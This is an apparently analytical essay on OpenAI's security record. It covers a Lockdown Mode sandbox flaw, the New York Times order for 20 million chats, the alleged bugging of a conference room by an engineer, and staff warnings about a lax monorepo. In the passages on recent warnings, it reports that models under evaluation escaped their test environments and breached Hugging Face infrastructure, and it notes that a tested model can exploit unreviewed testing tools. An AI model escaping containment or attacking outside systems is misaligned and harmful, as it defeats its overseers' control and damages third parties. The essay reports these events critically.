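Hard limits can also be bypassed. In November 2026 TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT showed previews of web code inside a sandbox, an area meant to isolate the code from everything else, but pop-up windows could escape from it. OpenAI patched the flaw. Ordinary software bugs like this one can be fixed in the usual way, which is an advantage over relying on a model's judgement.

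In July, Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August, as part of a cut in side projects, and move the browser's agent into the ChatGPT desktop app. The agent would therefore continue to read untrusted pages there.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

On 12 November 2025, three weeks after the Atlas post, Stuckey wrote about a court order requiring OpenAI to hand over user data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. On 7 November 2025, the magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the Times and other news organisations a random sample of 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.

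OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) carries Stuckey's signature and title, followed by a set of questions and answers. Stuckey argued that the Times's demand would expose highly personal conversations of people with no connection to the case. Stuckey also objected on security grounds, saying that OpenAI spends heavily on keeping this data from criminals and foreign intelligence services and would now have to hand it to the Times's lawyers and paid consultants. The questions and answers add that OpenAI had offered to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles and hand over only those, but the Times rejected the offer.

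Stuckey also said that OpenAI's long-term plans included client-side encryption, in which the user's device scrambles messages before sending them so that OpenAI can't read private conversations. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. The post said these features were in active development but gave no release date. It also didn't address the main difficulty, which is how ChatGPT would answer messages that OpenAI can't read.

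A Times spokesperson replied, "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk," according to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*. OpenAI would anonymise the chats, and a protective order would restrict who could see them. The spokesperson called OpenAI's statements purposely misleading and noted that the company's terms let it turn over chats in litigation.

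The Times had a point about what the post left out. Stuckey's signed statement doesn't mention that OpenAI would remove identifying details, which appears only in the questions and answers. Neither part explains where the figure of 20 million came from. The news organisations had asked for 120 million conversations in July, and OpenAI had offered 20 million, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. In October OpenAI proposed to hand over only the relevant chats instead, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). The two sides dispute whether they had ever agreed that OpenAI would hand over the whole sample.

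Lawyers were mostly unimpressed by OpenAI's response. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that it was reasonable as public relations but not as law. Ryan Kriger, a former Federal Trade Commission attorney, said that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. That is a little unfair, because many people want ChatGPT to remember their past conversations. But Stuckey's security argument supports Kriger's point, since nobody can demand or steal data that a company hasn't kept.

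*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that OpenAI's targeted search would have protected privacy much better, and doubts that anonymising the chats can keep them private. Even with names and passwords removed, a chat can identify its user if it tells a story that only that person could have told. But Kriger said he couldn't imagine the lawyers in the case trying to identify the users.

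On 13 November, Wang refused OpenAI's request to pause her order, and in early December she refused to reconsider it. In its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, OpenAI (2025) said the news organisations had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their claims of copying, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Stein upheld Wang's order on 5 January 2026. Wang had found that conversations that copied no articles still mattered because they bear on OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT competes with the originals. Stein accepted that users' privacy interests were sincere but thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough to protect them.

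OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied, under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case.

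## OpenAI's internal security since the appointment

When Stuckey arrived, OpenAI already knew that a hacker had read employees' discussions of its technology in 2023. Aschenbrenner had also complained to the board that foreign governments could steal the company's research and model weights. Two years after Stuckey's arrival, OpenAI had restricted access to much of its most sensitive work. But employees and outside researchers were still reporting serious problems, and federal prosecutors had accused an OpenAI engineer of bugging a conference room.

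### Access controls before and after the hire

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security to guard against corporate espionage. Under a practice called "tenting", only approved employees could work on a secret project, and they had to check that a colleague was also approved before discussing it. OpenAI also kept much of its proprietary technology on computers isolated from other networks, and put fingerprint readers on some rooms. To protect the model weights, it blocked internet connections that had not been explicitly approved.

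Tenting reduces how much a hacker can read through one stolen account, or a dishonest employee through their own. If OpenAI had applied it to the forum hacked in 2023, the intruder would have had less to copy. Blocking outbound connections helps against a thief who can already open the model weights, because the files are large and the thief has to send them somewhere.

Stuckey can't have introduced tenting, because OpenAI was already using it while developing o1, which it first released in September 2024, a month before Stuckey arrived. Stuckey may be responsible for some of the other controls, but the Financial Times mentioned the hire only as part of the same expansion of security and didn't credit Stuckey with any particular measure. It reported that OpenAI had sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of building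 that model partly by copying the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have put any CISO under pressure to tighten access.

### The device in the conference room

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) dates the discovery to 30 September. On 13 October the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who was then an engineer at OpenAI, and had charged him with installing the device.

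Reuters set out the allegations in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which AsiaOne reprinted. According to the authorities, Alfozan hid the device in toilet paper. A court filing alleges that he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters also reported that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia.

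No court had ruled on these allegations by early December. The hearings had been about whether to jail Alfozan before a trial. On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In late November, a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. He was to pay $500,000, and three long-term friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, reported that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case. On 3 December, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that prosecutors wanted the bond revoked because of his ties to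 Saudi Arabia. His attorney answered that he was complying fully with his release conditions and was not a flight risk.

Alfozan no longer works at OpenAI. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, told Reuters that the company's recent actions "show that programme doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively".

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI found the device, and federal agents made an arrest within two weeks. The charging document includes a surveillance still of a man it identifies as Alfozan looking behind the television where the device had been. The caption dates the still 5 October. If the camera recorded it that day, OpenAI had already found the device, and someone may have been watching the room to see who came back. By contrast, OpenAI's executives didn't report the 2023 breach to any law enforcement agency.

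Widmann's statement does not cover how long the listening device was in place or what it picked up. An outsider would need to know both to judge how well OpenAI did, because finding one is less impressive if it has been there for months.

The alleged searches are a harder problem for a security team than the device, because an employee who looks up executives' travel plans with a company tool hasn't broken into anything. Palantir's alert for privileged groups had a similar blind spot. OpenAI would have to compare what employees look up with what their jobs require, or block the tool from accessing such documents. An AI tool makes this more urgent because it can gather scattered details that an employee would otherwise have to find one by one.

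Alfozan joined OpenAI in 2025 after working at Meta, according to his LinkedIn profile, which Combs cites. OpenAI therefore hired him and gave him his access after Stuckey arrived. That doesn't make the case a failure by Stuckey, because even a company with a well-run insider threat programme will sometimes hire someone dishonest. The programme has to be judged partly on how quickly it detects them.

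### What employees told Reuters

The Reuters report, published on 3 November 2026, mainly described a longer history of warnings from staff. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had raised security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and its board. The employees argued that the company's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about its technology fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

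Their most specific complaint was about code. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, which let engineers find and change code from many projects in one place. According to the five people, anybody at OpenAI with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job.

The monorepo's size and complexity may have protected it somewhat for a long time, because an intruder could have spent weeks looking for anything useful. AI agents can now sift through that much material, as Reuters pointed out, so leaving the repository open has become more dangerous even if OpenAI changed nothing about it.

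Employees also worried about research documentation. OpenAI had kept much of it on GitHub and on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where a motivated intruder might find crucial information. Something similar happened in the 2023 breach.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It added that it stores some of its code outside the monorepo, along with the weights and other critical details of its models. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

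The two accounts are mostly compatible. The employees said "most" of the code was in one place, and OpenAI said "much" of its most sensitive work was somewhere else, so a fair amount of valuable research could still have been in the monorepo. Keeping the weights elsewhere is important, but Aschenbrenner had criticised the protection of algorithmic secrets as well as weights, and a competitor could learn a good deal about training methods from code alone.

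The best evidence on the monorepo comes from researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, and doesn't depend on anonymous sources or OpenAI's own description. They got into the repository from outside in less than 72 hours, proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code, according to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. Their work therefore doesn't test OpenAI's claim that it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere, but it does show that in 2026 a small team could still reach the repository that employees had been complaining about.

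### Which warnings came after October 2024

Only some of these warnings apply to Stuckey's time at OpenAI. The complaints that Reuters dated go back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, about two years before his appointment. Aschenbrenner's memo also came before the appointment. Reuters describes "years" of further complaints without dating them, so they may have come before or after October 2024. OpenAI clearly kept using the monorepo after that date, regardless of when employees first objected to it.

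A separate New York Times investigation, published in September 2026 and reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), describes more recent warnings. Two employees emailed top executives to raise the alarm about security months before OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environments and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was evaluating internally had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Fortune (2026) reported. The employees sent their emails months before that summer, almost certainly after Stuckey had joined.

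Three of Reuters's sources described a related weakness, according to Radar Digital. They said that researchers' changes to the internal tools used to test AI systems did not always go through regular security reviews. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. Security teams usually worry that intruders might exploit such tools, but an AI model under test can also exploit them from inside. Neither this account nor the New York Times investigation establishes that an unreviewed change caused the breach in July.

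The recent warnings closely resemble the earlier ones. Before ChatGPT, employees thought that management put competition ahead of security, and in 2026 the two who sent the emails were told that the release date came first. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. His post is consistent with what the employees said, but it describes the industry's incentives and isn't evidence of any particular flaw at OpenAI.

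Reuters's sources said that extra security controls take up engineering time, slow work and could complicate OpenAI's plans to go public, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Reuters also reported that fairly open research practices help AI companies recruit people and encourage creative work. A researcher who can't read a colleague's code may spend a month repeating it. These are good reasons not to restrict everything, but weaker reasons to leave testing tools unreviewed, because a review takes some time but doesn't stop researchers from sharing ideas.

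### Sottiaux's initiative and the security sprints

As of August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, had recently taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said that Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers that month to improve its security infrastructure.

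OpenAI gave a similar figure. According to EconoTimes, it said that 25% of its product engineers took part in its previous "security sprint", a concentrated effort to find and fix weaknesses. Reuters and OpenAI are probably describing the same effort, although "production" engineers usually keep systems running and "product" engineers build features for customers. If so, the reassignment may have been temporary. Engineers can fix many known flaws in a sprint, but keeping access lists up to date and reviewing changes to testing tools is year-round work.

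The August initiative came after the Hugging Face disclosure but before OpenAI found the recording device, so it can't have been a response to the Alfozan case. The July incident is a more plausible trigger. Moving a quarter of any engineering group is a major sacrifice for a company competing with rivals, and it is the best evidence that OpenAI's leaders had come to take internal security more seriously. It also suggests they thought the existing security programme needed much more help than it was getting.

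On 2 November, the day before Reuters published its investigation, OpenAI announced plans for another sprint. Researchers from Cathedral Systems, an outside security company, would work alongside OpenAI's staff and use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. OpenAI did not say when the sprint would begin.

OpenAI also raised its bug bounties, the rewards it pays independent researchers for reporting flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, gives the new terms:

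- Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex can earn a base reward of up to $30,000.
- Exceptional critical findings can earn a base reward of up to $100,000.
- Bonuses, including ones for high-quality reports and for researchers who keep contributing, can bring the total to $172,000.

The higher maximum comes from the bonuses, since the $100,000 limit for exceptional findings already existed. The change is larger for ordinary reports, where the midpoints of the award ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also agreed to apply the new ranges to reports still awaiting an award and to top up some recent payments.

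Higher rewards should bring in more reports, but OpenAI also has to act on them. The Straits Times reported that independent researchers had found several security flaws at OpenAI that were initially dismissed, while the company said it was committed to acting promptly on reported issues. Bounties also do little about insider threats, because they pay outsiders to find software flaws, and an employee who misuses legitimate access may not need one.

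### Stuckey and the 2026 response

It is unclear how much of this response Stuckey led, or whether Stuckey was still CISO at the time. Stuckey signed OpenAI's post about the New York Times lawsuit as CISO in November 2025 and commented publicly on the company's defences against prompt injection that December. Both statements came well before the events of summer and autumn 2026. Knight, who had shared the CISO role, had left OpenAI that January.

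Widmann replied to Reuters for OpenAI, and Radar Digital's summary of the investigation names her and Sottiaux but not Stuckey. His absence is weak evidence that he had left or lost influence, because companies usually answer questions about security failures through a spokesperson, especially during a criminal case.

Sottiaux's role is more informative because an executive from product development took charge of work that is normally the core of a CISO's job, securing a company's internal systems. The initiative probably needed engineers whom Sottiaux managed and a CISO did not. A security team can identify that too many people can read a repository, but the people who build the products that depend on it have to split it up without breaking them. The executive who sets their deadlines can also delay a release. A less likely explanation is that OpenAI may have lost confidence in its security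 leadership.
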